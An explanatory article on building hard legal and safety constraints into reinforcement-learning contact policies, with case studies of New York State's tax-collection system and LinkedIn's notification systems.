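# Hard legal and safety constraints on reinforcement-learning policies for customer contact

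## Contact policies, contact rules and hard constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of decisions, receives a score after each one, and adjusts later decisions to raise the total score. Companies and public agencies use it to decide whether to contact a particular customer now, and through which channel. A contact policy is the function that makes this decision for each customer at each moment. Laws and company rules forbid calls at night, texts without consent, and harassment, and they cap the number of contact attempts in a week. Training does not supply these limits, so engineers have to build them into the policy. Depending on how they do this, a limit may protect every customer or only the average one.

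### One customer, one overdue payment

Suppose a customer is twenty days late with a loan payment. The state is the lender's record of her: her balance, the days overdue, which messages she received and when, whether she answered, which channels she has agreed to, and her local time. The actions available to the lender's system are doing nothing, sending an email, sending a text or placing a call. If she pays, the system receives a reward, such as the amount paid. Then the record changes and the system makes its next decision.

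Actual systems differ mostly in what goes on each list. Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, built a simulator of debt collection with five options: no contact, text message, app message, phone call and a visit in person. Each contact carried a discount of up to 55% on the debt. At LinkedIn, Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, used only two options, sending the notification at the head of the queue or putting it back. The reward was a visit to the site before the next decision. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) proposes a similar design for patients who have just left hospital. Its state includes contact history and consent, and its channels range from an AI voice agent to a home visit by a health worker.

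Reinforcement learning trains a policy to weigh a contact's immediate benefit against its effect on later options. A simpler system would send whichever message is likeliest to get a response today. The customer may pay, but she may also tire of the messages and block the number or withdraw consent, which closes a channel. Where a cap applies, a call on Monday can use up the call that would have reached her on Friday, when her wages arrive. LinkedIn's earlier system predicted how much a notification would raise the chance of a visit and sent it if the gain passed a threshold. With the threshold at zero, it would send every notification with any short-term benefit, which Yuan and colleagues expected to annoy users and reduce visits in the long run.

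The standard model of such a sequence is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

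$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, earlier history does not affect what happens next. Designers satisfy it by including the relevant history in the state, as LinkedIn did with the number of notifications sent in the past 24 hours. The state must also include the facts that contact rules depend on, because otherwise the policy can comply only by chance or by being overly cautious.

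### Why a limit on the average is not a hard limit

A constrained MDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a bound $d$, and admits only policies that stay within the bound. In the form that most methods use, as Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the limit applies to the expected discounted cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

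Suppose the cost is the number of messages a customer receives in a week. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance and over starting states, which here means over customers. With weekly steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, a steady two messages a week has a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so setting $d = 20$ looks like a cap of two a week.

A policy could send six messages a week to 20% of customers and one a week to the other 80%. The average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 messages a week, and the discounted total is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20. The policy meets the constraint exactly, even though one customer in five gets three times the cap. Maximising the reward should produce roughly this policy if a fifth of customers respond to repetition and the rest do not.

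Discounting also creates a gap over time. Even for a single customer, with no averaging across people, the discounted total stays under 20 if the policy sends no messages for ten weeks and then five a week for ever, because the later messages count for so little.

*Next Best Action* (Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues, 2026) models coupon targeting at the ride-hailing company Lyft as a constrained MDP with both kinds of limit. The exposure limit, which is meant to protect against user fatigue, bounds the long-run frequency of an action, for example to 5% of all interactions. The eligibility limit is the only hard one. It sets the frequency of an invalid combination of state and action to zero, so that the combination never occurs. In the case study, the state was one of eight customer groups defined by recent rides, with no record of past coupons, so the policy could not count how many coupons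 an individual had received. This hardly matters for coupons, but a debt collector that mistook the same exposure limit for a cap on calls per person would risk breaking the law by calling someone too often.

A hard constraint is a limit that every contact must respect, whatever reward is lost. A soft constraint only has to hold on average, or penalizes breaches, so individual breaches remain possible. Other constraints fall between the two. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common formulations, including limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. A 1% chance of breach per customer means about ten thousand breaches across a million customers.

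McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, wrote down the version that comes closest to a legal cap. The running total of cost must stay within a budget $B$ at every moment, with probability one:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\left[\;\sum_{k=0}^{t} c(s_k,a_k)\le B\ \text{ for every } t\;\right]=1$$

They proved that a policy that is optimal under an average limit can violate this one by any amount. Lowering the average limit until nobody exceeds the cap prevents this, but it can sacrifice any amount of reward. In the example above, cutting everyone's contact to a third would bring the heavily contacted customers down from six messages to two, but it would leave the other 80% with one message every three weeks.

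A policy can stay within a contact budget if the running total is added to its state and it may take only actions that are certain to keep the total within the budget. Adding history in this way is called state augmentation. Without it, a policy with one text left must either always hold back or risk a breach. The general problem is computationally hard, even to approximate, but McMahan and Zhu also showed that it stays manageable when the costs are simple numbers, as they are when each phone call adds one to a count. Doing nothing adds zero and is nearly always available, so the policy cannot run out of permitted actions, except when a rule requires a notice by some date and silence becomes the breach. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reports a 2025 construction that guarantees safety without losing the constrained optimum, provided the safety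 dynamics are known, as they are for a call counter.

Tracking the remaining budget does not by itself make a limit hard, though. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) also includes the remaining budget in the state and, in theory, assigns an infinite penalty once it falls below zero. Because training needs a finite value, the working version uses a large finite penalty instead. The policy can then account for the limit much better, but it may still exceed it if the expected reward outweighs the penalty.

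### Four forms of contact rule

Contact rules come from statutes, regulators, contracts and marketing departments. For the purpose of encoding them, their origin matters less than their form.

Some rules forbid an action at the current moment, such as contacting someone during quiet hours or without consent. The system can check these rules from the current state alone if the state includes the recipient's local time and a consent record for each channel. But these data can be unreliable. A phone number's area code only suggests where its owner is, and a consent flag shows that someone recorded consent but not whether the consent was valid.

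Other rules limit the number of contacts within a time window. Pega Academy's *Contact policy types*, a training page from a vendor of customer-decision software, gives the example of no more than two promotional emails a month. Its limits apply to each channel separately, so a customer could still receive two emails, two texts and two calls unless the company adds a total limit. The page also describes a rule that withholds a credit card offer for 60 days if the customer ignores it twice within 30 days. The state can contain enough information to apply all these rules, but for a sliding window it must include the dates of past contacts as well as their number. For example, under a cap of seven calls in any seven consecutive days, two customers who have each had seven calls may need different treatment. One who received her first call six days ago may be called again tomorrow, while one who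 received all seven yesterday may not be called for most of a week.

Other rules require the steps within a contact to follow a set order. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, built a Thai voice agent for debt collection that must confirm it is speaking to the debtor before it mentions the debt. The state therefore has to record how far the conversation has got. Their system can lock a tool until a condition holds, so that, for example, the agent cannot read the account until the person has confirmed their name. It also limits the agent to a catalogue of approved sentences, so the agent cannot make threats. However, picking the right sentence at the right point still depends on training. Training raised the number of test scenarios the agent passed from 15 to 40 out of 43, and the remaining failures show that this part of the rule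 was still a soft constraint.

Finally, there are open standards, such as duties not to harass people or exploit their vulnerability. No database entry settles whether a fifth polite call to a recently bereaved customer is harassment, and the relevant facts may not be recorded at all. Prado and colleagues point out that even detailed collection logs can omit hardship. A company can write a numerical stand-in that a machine can enforce, such as a limit of one call a week to anyone who has mentioned an illness, but someone must still judge whether that limit satisfies the duty.

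In a representative deployment described by Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues, software could check 8 of the 35 constraints outside the basic conversation flow. The other 27 were prose instructions to the model with no automatic verification. Not all 27 are open standards, since the list mixes legal duties with creditors' house rules and some of it could probably be formalised with more work. Still, the count suggests that much of a compliance manual will be hard to turn into code.

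### Where a limit can sit

Engineers can apply a limit through the reward, by subtracting a penalty for each breach. They often let an algorithm adjust the penalty during training, using a Lagrange multiplier. They can also apply a limit through an action mask, which restricts the policy to the actions allowed in the current state, or through a post-decision filter, which checks the chosen action and blocks or changes it if it breaks a rule.

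A penalty in the reward is always a soft constraint. If the penalty for a breach is 50 and a late-evening call raises the expected payment by 80, the trained policy places the call. Raising the penalty helps only until a customer has a large enough debt, because in collections the reward grows with the balance. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) also note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the designer may overlook a detail in the reward, and that even a correct reward does not guarantee safe behaviour in states unlike those seen in training.

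Masks and filters can both enforce hard constraints, but they affect the rest of the decision differently. If a mask removes "call" at ten in the evening, the policy ranks the remaining options and may send an email or wait until morning. A policy trained with the mask can also account for contact limits when it plans, for example by saving the week's last permitted call for payday. If the company instead adds a filter after training, the filter typically blocks a forbidden call without substituting another action, even though an email might have been lawful and useful.

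The filter can substitute another action for a prohibited one, but someone has to decide how it chooses the substitute. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish replacement, which uses a fallback or a random safe action, from projection, which uses the nearest safe action. They note that a measure of distance may not exist when the actions are separate options. Contact channels have this problem, since it is not obvious whether a text or no contact is closer to a phone call. The substitute also has to pass the same checks, or the filter could replace a call at the wrong hour with a text the customer hasn't consented to.

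In their experiments on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone, every masking, replacement and projection method kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. I would not assume that ranking holds for debt collection, where there are few actions and the rules are simple to evaluate. But the safety guarantee still requires the check to cover everything relevant to safety. If a mask counts the calls from one department but misses those from an outside agency, the total can exceed the limit.

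### Learning from logs instead of from customers

In its textbook form, reinforcement learning works by trying an action, seeing the result and trying something else. Early in training, many of the program's choices are close to random. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that a half-trained system could send inappropriate or excessive notifications. Where contact rules have legal force, this experimentation can break the law as well as annoy customers. A call outside permitted hours breaks the rule even if the program chose the time at random. A series of individually permitted calls, placed at random to see what happens, might add up to harassment under an open standard.

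The usual approach is offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed log of past decisions. Each entry contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The new policy is not used to contact customers until training is complete. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) reports that New York State's tax department used constrained offline reinforcement learning for debt collection.

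This removes the experiment but leaves two problems for hard limits. If the old collectors sometimes called too often and the calls brought in money, the log contains breaches with high rewards, and training will favour them. If the old collectors never called at night, the log holds no evidence about night calls, so the value that the new policy assigns to one is what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls "pure extrapolation" and may be high for no reason. The company therefore still needs the mask, whether or not its past conduct was lawful.

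Logs can also mislead about which lawful policy is best. Estimating from old logs how a new policy would have performed is called off-policy evaluation, and Prado and colleagues built their simulator to test it. In their simulated world, collectors sent more visits to borrowers with hidden difficulties, who were less likely to pay anyway. Visits therefore looked less effective than they were, and the standard estimates undervalued a policy of visiting everyone by about a fifth. When the researchers measured success in cash, visits were actually the best of four candidate policies, yet a standard estimator picked them in only 1 of 40 runs with this hidden influence. (The simulation leaves out the cost of visits and the welfare of borrowers, so the result is no case for sending collectors to people's doors.)

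Random assignment removes most of the bias, because visits no longer depend on hardship, but it requires many contacts. Prado and colleagues randomised 8% of decisions, about 59,000 per run, all of them active contacts split evenly across the four channels. In a real portfolio, that would mean nearly 15,000 randomly assigned home visits. Even so, only around 1,300 to 1,450 of the random decisions matched any one policy under test, and the estimates had margins of error about three times as wide as those from the full logs.

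A lender therefore has reason to experiment, but must keep the experiment small for legal reasons. LinkedIn combined offline training with what Yuan and colleagues call well-controlled online exploration. For a collector, such control means at least applying the mask before drawing the random action, so that the draw includes only contacts that the checkable rules allow.

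## Tax collection in New York State: legal rules as lists of permitted actions

In December 2009 the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance began using reinforcement learning to decide what to do next about each overdue tax debt. The policy could choose only from a list of actions that the law and the department's own rules allowed for that taxpayer at that time. The department built the system with IBM, and staff of both described it in two papers. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) explains the method, and *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) reports the first year's results.

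### The same steps for every debtor

The department collects over $1 billion a year in overdue tax from more than a million debtors. Between 1995 and 2005 it doubled its yearly collections while cutting staff by 30%, largely by replacing visits to homes and businesses with a call centre. But it still used crude methods to choose among cases. Managers sent business debts above a certain amount to field agents, although a phone call would have settled many of them at a fraction of the cost. Other cases stayed in the call centre so long that the business had closed by the time an agent visited.

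Within the call centre, every case followed the same path. Staff phoned the taxpayer first, and if that failed, the department issued a tax warrant. This is a public filing that gives the state a claim on the debtor's property, not a warrant for arrest. If the department could then find a bank account or an employer, it issued a levy, which orders a third party such as a bank to hand over the debtor's money, or a wage garnishment. Miller and colleagues thought this process was wasteful and unfair, because staff phoned chronic defaulters even though the call was unlikely to work, and made no extra effort to reach people with a long record of paying on time before enforcement began.

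The law required the state to file a warrant before it could levy. A warrant may bring in no money when the department issues it, so a system that scored each action by its immediate return would issue too few warrants and then have few cases it could levy. The department needed a method, such as an MDP, that credits a warrant with the money later steps collect.

### Eleven actions and a limited number of staff hours

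The department first discussed the project with IBM in 2005 and spent about $4 million on it. The finished system chose among eleven actions. Abe and colleagues list them with the staff time each one took and an upper limit on its daily use:

| Action | Staff hours per case | Upper limit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Contact by mail | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Contact by phone | 0.14 | 2,000 |
| Create a warrant | 0.01 | 5,000 |
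| Garnish wages (an "income execution") | 0.01 | 10 |
| Create a levy | 0.09 | 5,000 |
| Field visit (district offices only) | 0.625 | 5,000 |
| Transfer to a district office | 0 | 5,910 |
| Transfer to the high-value team | 0 | 330 |
| Transfer to collection vendors | 0 | 340 |
| Transfer to individual case enforcement | 0 | 100 |
| No action | 0 | 100,000 |

Only letters, calls and visits are contacts in the ordinary sense. Warrants, levies and garnishments change the taxpayer's legal position, so using one by mistake harms the taxpayer more than an unwanted call.

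Staff time was the scarce resource. In the paper's example, the call centre had 225 staff hours a day, enough for about 1,600 phone calls if its staff did nothing else. Transferring a case took no staff time but created work for the district office that received it, so the department also capped the number of transfers to each office. One small office, with 30 staff hours a day, could receive at most 45 new cases.

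Each taxpayer's state consisted of about 200 features, including the balance owed, tax paid last year, payments since the last collection action, past bankruptcies and days since the last warrant. The department kept dated histories of over two million taxpayers, from which it could reconstruct what it had known on any past day. Training used a couple of hundred thousand of these histories, with five to ten snapshots each, or about a million records. The reinforcement learning was offline, using records of the old process. The reward was the money collected, with an option to include other measures of compliance.

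### From 300 rules to a row of yes and no

Department staff wrote about 300 legal and business rules. A separate program, called a rules engine, applied these rules to each taxpayer's features to determine whether each action was permitted.

Abe and colleagues list four of the rules. Rule 2601 forbids a levy "unless the taxpayer has at least one perfected warrant", meaning one whose filing has given the state its claim on the property. Rule 2000.1 allows contact only if the taxpayer has an open, matured assessment. Rule 502.12 forbids sending collection letters to invalid addresses, and rule 2005.9 forbids contact by mail while the taxpayer has an active 30-day promise to pay.

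Suppose a taxpayer has a matured debt and a valid address, but no promise to pay and no warrant. Under these four rules alone, her row has a yes for a letter, a call and a warrant, and a no for a levy. Once the department perfects a warrant, the levy entry changes to yes. If she then promises to pay within 30 days, the letter entry changes to no until the promise lapses.

The row is an action mask. It gives all rules the same force, so an internal rule about bad addresses is enforced as strictly as a statute. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a simple system, but staff have to decide which of their usual practices should be absolute rules.

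A mask of this kind also has to cover each action separately. Rule 2005.9 blocks letters to someone who has promised to pay, but it doesn't block phone calls. Another of the 300 rules may well do so. If none does, the policy can call people who have just promised to pay, and it will if such calls brought in money in the past. None of the four printed rules limits the number of contacts within a sliding window, which is the form American limits on collection calls take.

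### Dividing the work by linear program

The mask allowed several actions for most taxpayers, but there were not enough staff hours to take the most productive one in every case. The system therefore chose actions for all taxpayers together.

The system first sorted taxpayers into segments with similar expected responses to each action. The designers based the first split on the stage of the case, such as "in the call centre, no warrant", and let a statistical program choose the remaining splits. Within each segment, a regression estimated how much each action would add to long-run collections. The system then divided each segment into micro-segments of taxpayers with the same current office, the same district office to receive the case after a transfer, and the same row of permitted actions.

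Because everyone in a micro-segment had the same options and the same estimated returns, the optimiser only had to decide how many of them should get each action. Write $M(x,a)$ for the number of taxpayers in micro-segment $x$ who receive action $a$, and $R(x,a)$ for the estimated return. In slightly simplified notation, the problem is

$$\max_{M}\;\sum_{x}\sum_{a} R(x,a)\,M(x,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a} M(x,a)=N_x,\qquad \sum_{x\in o}\sum_{a} h_a\,M(x,a)\le H_o,\qquad M(x,a)=0\ \text{ if } a \text{ is forbidden in } x.$$

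The first condition gives each of the $N_x$ taxpayers exactly one action, which may be no action. The second keeps the work of each office $o$ within its daily hours $H_o$, where $h_a$ is the time that action $a$ takes. The third applies the mask. The upper limits in the table add conditions of the same kind. Every expression is a sum of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, and standard software can solve very large linear programs quickly.

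Suppose an office has 14 staff hours and 200 cases. A levy is worth $500 and takes 0.09 hours, and a call is worth $60 and takes 0.14. If the rules permit a levy in 100 of the cases, the best plan is to levy all 100, which takes 9 hours, use the remaining 5 hours to call 35 of the others, and take no action on the other 65. If ten of the first hundred turn out to have no perfected warrant, they move into a different micro-segment, where the number of levies must be zero. The office then levies 90 people and has time for 42 calls. This plan brings in less money, but the program cannot relax the rule to avoid the loss.

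The solution specifies how many taxpayers in each micro-segment should receive each action, but not which ones. A taxpayer's probability of receiving an action is the micro-segment's count for that action divided by its size, so two people with identical options and similar records can receive different treatment by chance. One published segment contains taxpayers who paid tax last year, have made no recent payment and still owe a substantial amount that looks collectible. The engine assigned 201 of them to a district office and no action to the other 1,424. Abe and colleagues attribute the split to the offices' limited capacity. The papers do not discuss whether a tax agency should decide by chance which debtors to leave alone.

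### How the system learned the value of a warrant

The returns $R(x,a)$ have to include money that arrives several steps later. The program estimated them in rounds. In the basic version of the method, round one counts only immediate collections. Each later round adds the discounted value, from the round before, of the action that the policy would take next:

$$V_t(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\,V_{t-1}\big(s',\pi_t^{*}(s')\big)\right]$$

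Here $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\pi_t^{*}$ is the best policy that respects the staff limits and the permitted actions.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a phone call collects $40 on average and leaves the debt open, a warrant collects nothing, and a levy collects $500 and closes the case. In round one, for a taxpayer without a warrant, the call scores 40 and the warrant 0, so phoning looks better. In round two, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the call scores 40 + 0.9 × 40 = 76, while the warrant scores 0 + 0.9 × 500 = 450 because it leads to a state in which the mask permits a levy. The sequence "warrant, then levy" therefore follows from the rule that forbids a levy without a warrant and the record of what levies collect, and nobody has to program it.

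Staff limits change which action scores higher. If the office has time to levy only one in twenty taxpayers with warrants and phones the rest, the state after a warrant is worth 0.05 × 500 + 0.95 × 40 = 63. The warrant then scores 0.9 × 63, or about 57, which is less than the call. The designers solved the linear program inside every round of training because a program that learned values as if staff time were unlimited would issue warrants for levies that nobody had time to serve.

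The deployed version also adjusted for time, because collectors had acted at irregular intervals and the same gain might have taken a week in one case and six months in another. It used advantage updating, which compares each action with the best one available in the same state and divides the difference by the time until the next decision. The constrained version compares each action with the allocation from the linear program instead.

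One of the printed segments fits this account. It contains taxpayers in the call centre who have no warrant against them and have at least one financial source that a levy could reach. The engine recommended a warrant for 5,103 of them and no action for 152. A warrant does not require such a source, so Abe and colleagues took the condition as a sign that the recommendations took a later levy into account.

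They also tested the method on two marketing datasets, from a charity's mailings and the department store Saks Fifth Avenue. On each, they compared learning under resource limits with ordinary reinforcement learning that applied the same limits only when it allocated actions. Both methods improved on the past policy, and learning under the limits did better in later rounds. On the charity data, the final difference was about 4% of the old policy's reward. They invented the resource limits for these tests, and the datasets contained no legal rules. The result still supports training with a constraint instead of adding it afterwards, at least where one action uses up a resource that a later action needs.

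### Two kinds of limit in one program

The discounted total that a standard constrained MDP bounds would be the wrong limit for a call centre, which cannot use 400 hours today on the promise of an idle month. Abe and colleagues therefore removed the sum over time. For each resource $i$, their version requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\left[\sum_a C_i(s,a)\,\pi(s,a)\right]\le B_i'$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of taxpayers across states, $C_i$ is the amount of the resource that an action uses and $B_i'$ is the amount available. The limit has to hold in every round of training and at every allocation.

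This simplification assumes that the mix of taxpayers stays roughly stable under any policy. The authors argue that present collection actions will not change the mix much. If the mix did shift a lot, for example through a sharp rise in the share of debtors with warrants, the program's estimate of the staff time needed for later levies would be wrong, and so its estimate of a warrant's value now would be wrong too. Today's allocation would still stay within today's staff hours, because the linear program uses the cases and staff actually available.

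The limit is still an average over people. That is harmless for staff time, but only the permitted-action row protected individual taxpayers, since it applied to each case separately.

### What people checked

A project team of 5 to 15 people validated the rules and the resulting allocations, and oversaw the staff limits and other settings. Between 30 and 40 call-centre agents saw recommended actions on their screens. Hundreds of agents in specialised offices did not see recommendations for each step, and the system affected only which cases they received. Another module adjusted recommendations for connected taxpayers, for instance to avoid sending related cases to different offices.

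Miller and colleagues report over 30,000 automated collection actions a week, alongside more than 8,000 pieces of work that needed a person. A team of fifteen could hardly have read each of the automated actions, so it presumably reviewed rules, totals and samples. Neither paper reports how many faulty rules the team found or how many actions later proved unlawful, and neither describes a formal check that the 300 rules were complete and consistent. The mask guaranteed that the policy followed the catalogue, but the people who wrote and reviewed the catalogue had to make sure it matched the law.

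### Estimates from old records

Before they had results from live use, the designers estimated the new policy's performance from the department's past decisions. They used importance weighting, a form of off-policy evaluation that gives more weight to past actions the new policy would choose more often:

$$\hat R(\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,R_{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

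Here $\pi$ is the old policy, $\pi'$ the new one, and $R_\pi(s,a)$ the money collected after an action under the old policy. Suppose that under the old policy, collectors phoned 80% of taxpayers in one segment and issued warrants for the other 20%, and that collections averaged $100 after a call and $300 after a warrant. The old policy earned 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 300 = $140 per case. A new policy that issues warrants for 90% and phones the rest would earn an estimated 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 300 = $280.

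By this measure the new policy did much better than the old one and improved over six rounds of training. But the estimate credits the new policy with only one action and assumes that the old collectors handle everything afterwards, so it does not measure a full sequence of new decisions. It may also have the bias that Prado and colleagues found in their simulation. If collectors had issued warrants mainly when they had heard of a hidden bank account, the $300 partly reflects the account. The department also had to estimate the old policy's probabilities from its records, since nobody had written them down.

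### The first year's results

Collections rose by $83 million, or 8.22%, from 2009 to 2010. The usual yearly rise was 2 to 4%, so Miller and colleagues credited the system with $40 million to $50 million in its first year and projected $120 million to $150 million over three years.

The department issued 9% fewer warrants and collected 22% more per warrant. It served 3% fewer levies and collected 11% more per levy. These figures imply that total revenue rose by about 11% from warrants and 8% from levies, so the higher averages cannot be due only to dropping the least promising cases. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2011), a short follow-up under the same title, reports that 35,000 taxpayers were spared a warrant or levy and calls the outcome "a win for all".

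These results compare 2010 with 2009. The department had no holdout group of similar taxpayers who stayed on the old path, so it could not measure what it would have collected in 2010 without the system. Miller and colleagues argue that conditions favoured a smaller rise. Collections had been unusually high in 2009 because New York had just begun requiring banks to match their account holders against the state's list of debtors, and the first match turned up many new accounts to levy. In 2010 the economy was weak and the department could not replace staff who left. It had forecast growth of only 3%, nearly all of it from the new system.

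Other changes worked in the opposite direction. According to INFORMS (2011), the professional society that made the project a finalist for its annual prize, the governor was asking the division to collect more to reduce the budget deficit. The state also offered people with old tax debts up to 80% off penalties and interest, according to Long Island Press' *From the Desk of Senator Kemp Hannon* (2010). Neither paper mentions this discount. It ran from 15 January to 15 March 2010, and the state's budget office expected it to raise $250 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Flanagan Making Residents Aware Of State Tax Program* (2010).

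The $250 million expected from the discount is three times the $83 million rise in collections. If the rise includes money from the discount, the discount could explain all of it, and perhaps some of the fall in warrants too, since people who settle their debts need no enforcement. The department forecast growth of only 3%, which gives some reason to think it counted the discount separately, but it may have made that forecast before the discount. On the published evidence, the system probably had a real benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

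The system could run two models side by side until one was clearly better. Using the old fixed path as one of the two would have provided a control group, but the papers report no results from such a comparison.

They also contain no direct measure of harm. The drop in warrants and levies matters because both can damage a person's credit or empty a bank account. But a count of actions does not show who received them, how many were mistaken or how many caused hardship. Some of this data would have been easy to collect. Under current procedure, described on the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance's *Levies* page, a bank may answer a levy by reporting that the account holds only exempt money, such as Social Security or disability benefits. The share of levies that get this answer would be a simple measure of how often the department levies accounts holding only money it may not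 take. Training a system on dollars collected penalizes these levies only for the staff time they waste.

### After 2012

The department called the project the Case Identification and Selection System, and later descriptions of that system concern audit selection rather than collections. In 2014, Tax Stringer's *Important New York Initiatives to Fight Tax Fraud* presented it as a program for choosing whom to audit. *Using Data in Audit Operations* (2019), by Carzo and Dence, two of the department's audit managers, also listed it under audit selection, along with business rules and predictive models. It is unclear whether the collections engine is still running.

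If it is, its rules have needed maintenance. The department still has to file a warrant before it serves a levy, but that has never been the only condition. Public.Law's *N.Y. Tax Law Section 3016* also requires a prominent written notice telling the taxpayer in plain language about the state's power to levy. A catalogue with rule 2601 but no rule about the notice would permit some unlawful levies.

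The meaning of a term in a rule can also change. Until 2025, filing with the county clerk established the state's priority over other creditors, and the state complained of delays at that step in its memorandum supporting the new law. Under the law signed in May 2025, the claim on the debtor's property takes effect when the department files the warrant electronically with the Department of State, as Hodgson Russ' *Tax Provisions of Interest in the Enacted 2025-26 New York Budget Bill* (2025) explains. The wording of rule 2601 could stay the same, but if the software still counted a warrant as perfected only after the county had processed it, the feature behind the rule would be wrong and the mask would block levies that the law allows.

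The rules on wage garnishment have changed more. Miller and colleagues write that the department needs a warrant to garnish wages, as it does for levies. Section 174-c of the Tax Law removes that requirement for individuals who have not paid within 21 days of a notice and demand, or within ten business days if they owe $100,000 or more. To encode this exception, the state representation must include the date of the notice, the amount owed, whether the debtor is an individual, and the date on which the department could first have filed a warrant, because the power lasts six years from then. The section may also expire. A 2024 copy of the New York State Senate's *Service of income execution without filing a warrant* gives 1 April 2025 as the date of repeal, but FindLaw still showed the section as current on 1 January 2026, which suggests, but does not confirm, that it was extended. The catalogue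 would forbid lawful garnishments if it omitted the exception, and would permit unlawful ones if it kept the exception after it expired.

Correcting the list of permitted actions would make the next decision lawful, but the policy's learned values would still be out of date. Part of a warrant's estimated value came from the later actions it made possible. Where the department can garnish wages without a warrant, that part shrinks, and a policy trained under the old rule will keep issuing warrants that are no longer needed. The department would also have to retrain the policy with the corrected list.

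## Notification systems at LinkedIn and Acordo Certo: limits priced into the reward or applied afterwards

The New York tax department removed forbidden actions before its policy chose among the rest. LinkedIn instead subtracted a penalty from the reward for each notification, so that the policy would send only those valuable enough to outweigh it. Acordo Certo, a Brazilian platform for negotiating overdue debts, also penalized messages, then blocked any that broke a business rule. With a penalty alone, any message that is valuable enough still gets sent. Blocking messages after the policy chooses them can stop every forbidden one, but it can also distort the records the policy learns from.

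### What LinkedIn wants from a notification

Some of LinkedIn's notifications are urgent, such as news of a live video, while others, such as a colleague's work anniversary, can wait for days. Yuan and colleagues' policy handles only those that can wait and reconsiders each user's queue every few hours. The system in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* also handles urgent ones, and if it holds back an urgent notification, the user never gets it.

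LinkedIn judges the results by sessions, clicks and the number of notifications sent (volume). A session is a visit to the site, which ends after 30 minutes without activity. The company wants to keep volume down, even though sending more notifications can bring more visits in the short run.

Yuan and colleagues rewarded visits alone and relied on the policy to learn that too many notifications reduce later visits. The multi-objective system adds up all three aims:

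$$r = w_s m_s + w_c m_c - w_v m_v$$

$m_s$ is the number of visits before the next decision, and $m_c$ is the predicted chance of a click. $m_v$ is 1 if the policy sends the notification and 0 otherwise, so the weight $w_v$ is the penalty for sending one notification.

Suppose a visit is worth 1, a click is worth 0.2, and the penalty for each notification is 0.05. A notification that adds 0.04 expected visits and has a 10% chance of a click is worth 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, so the policy sends it, leaving aside any effect on later decisions. If the penalty were 0.07, the policy would not send it. But if every notification to a user were worth 0.2, that user would receive all of them under either penalty. Neither LinkedIn paper describes a cap on the notifications one person can receive.

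To test how the weights affect notification volume, the LinkedIn team trained policies with four different weights on predicted sessions, ten times each to allow for chance, and kept the other weights fixed. As the weight rose, the policies sent more notifications and gained more predicted sessions. Raising the weight on sessions has much the same effect as lowering the penalty for sending a notification. To choose the weights, the team started from past experiments, trained policies for many combinations and picked the best by offline evaluation. The reward in an earlier Facebook system of this type can also include a penalty for sending, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

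### Caution about actions missing from the log

Both LinkedIn systems learned from one week of logs on a small percentage of users. During that week the old policy made most decisions and the system made a small share at random. Training estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, meaning the discounted reward to expect from taking that action and then choosing well. For each entry in the log, it moves the estimate towards

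$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum causes trouble when the log is fixed. If training happens to overestimate an action that the log rarely contains, the maximum selects that action and passes the error back to earlier states. A policy learning from live users would try the action and find out that it was worth less.

Conservative Q-learning, which the multi-objective system used, reduces this error by adding a penalty for each logged state and action:

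$$\alpha\left(\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\right)$$

The logarithm is close to the highest estimated value in that state, so the penalty is large when an action other than the logged one has the highest estimate. Suppose the old policy held the notification, and the current estimates are 2 for "hold" and 5 for "send". With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is about 3.05. If the estimate for "send" falls to 1, the penalty falls to 0.31. Training therefore lowers high estimates that the logged rewards do not support.

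The penalty steers the policy away from actions with little evidence in the log, but this doesn't necessarily protect customers from excessive contact. If the old policy sent one group far too many notifications, the log contains plenty of evidence about sending to that group, and the penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one.
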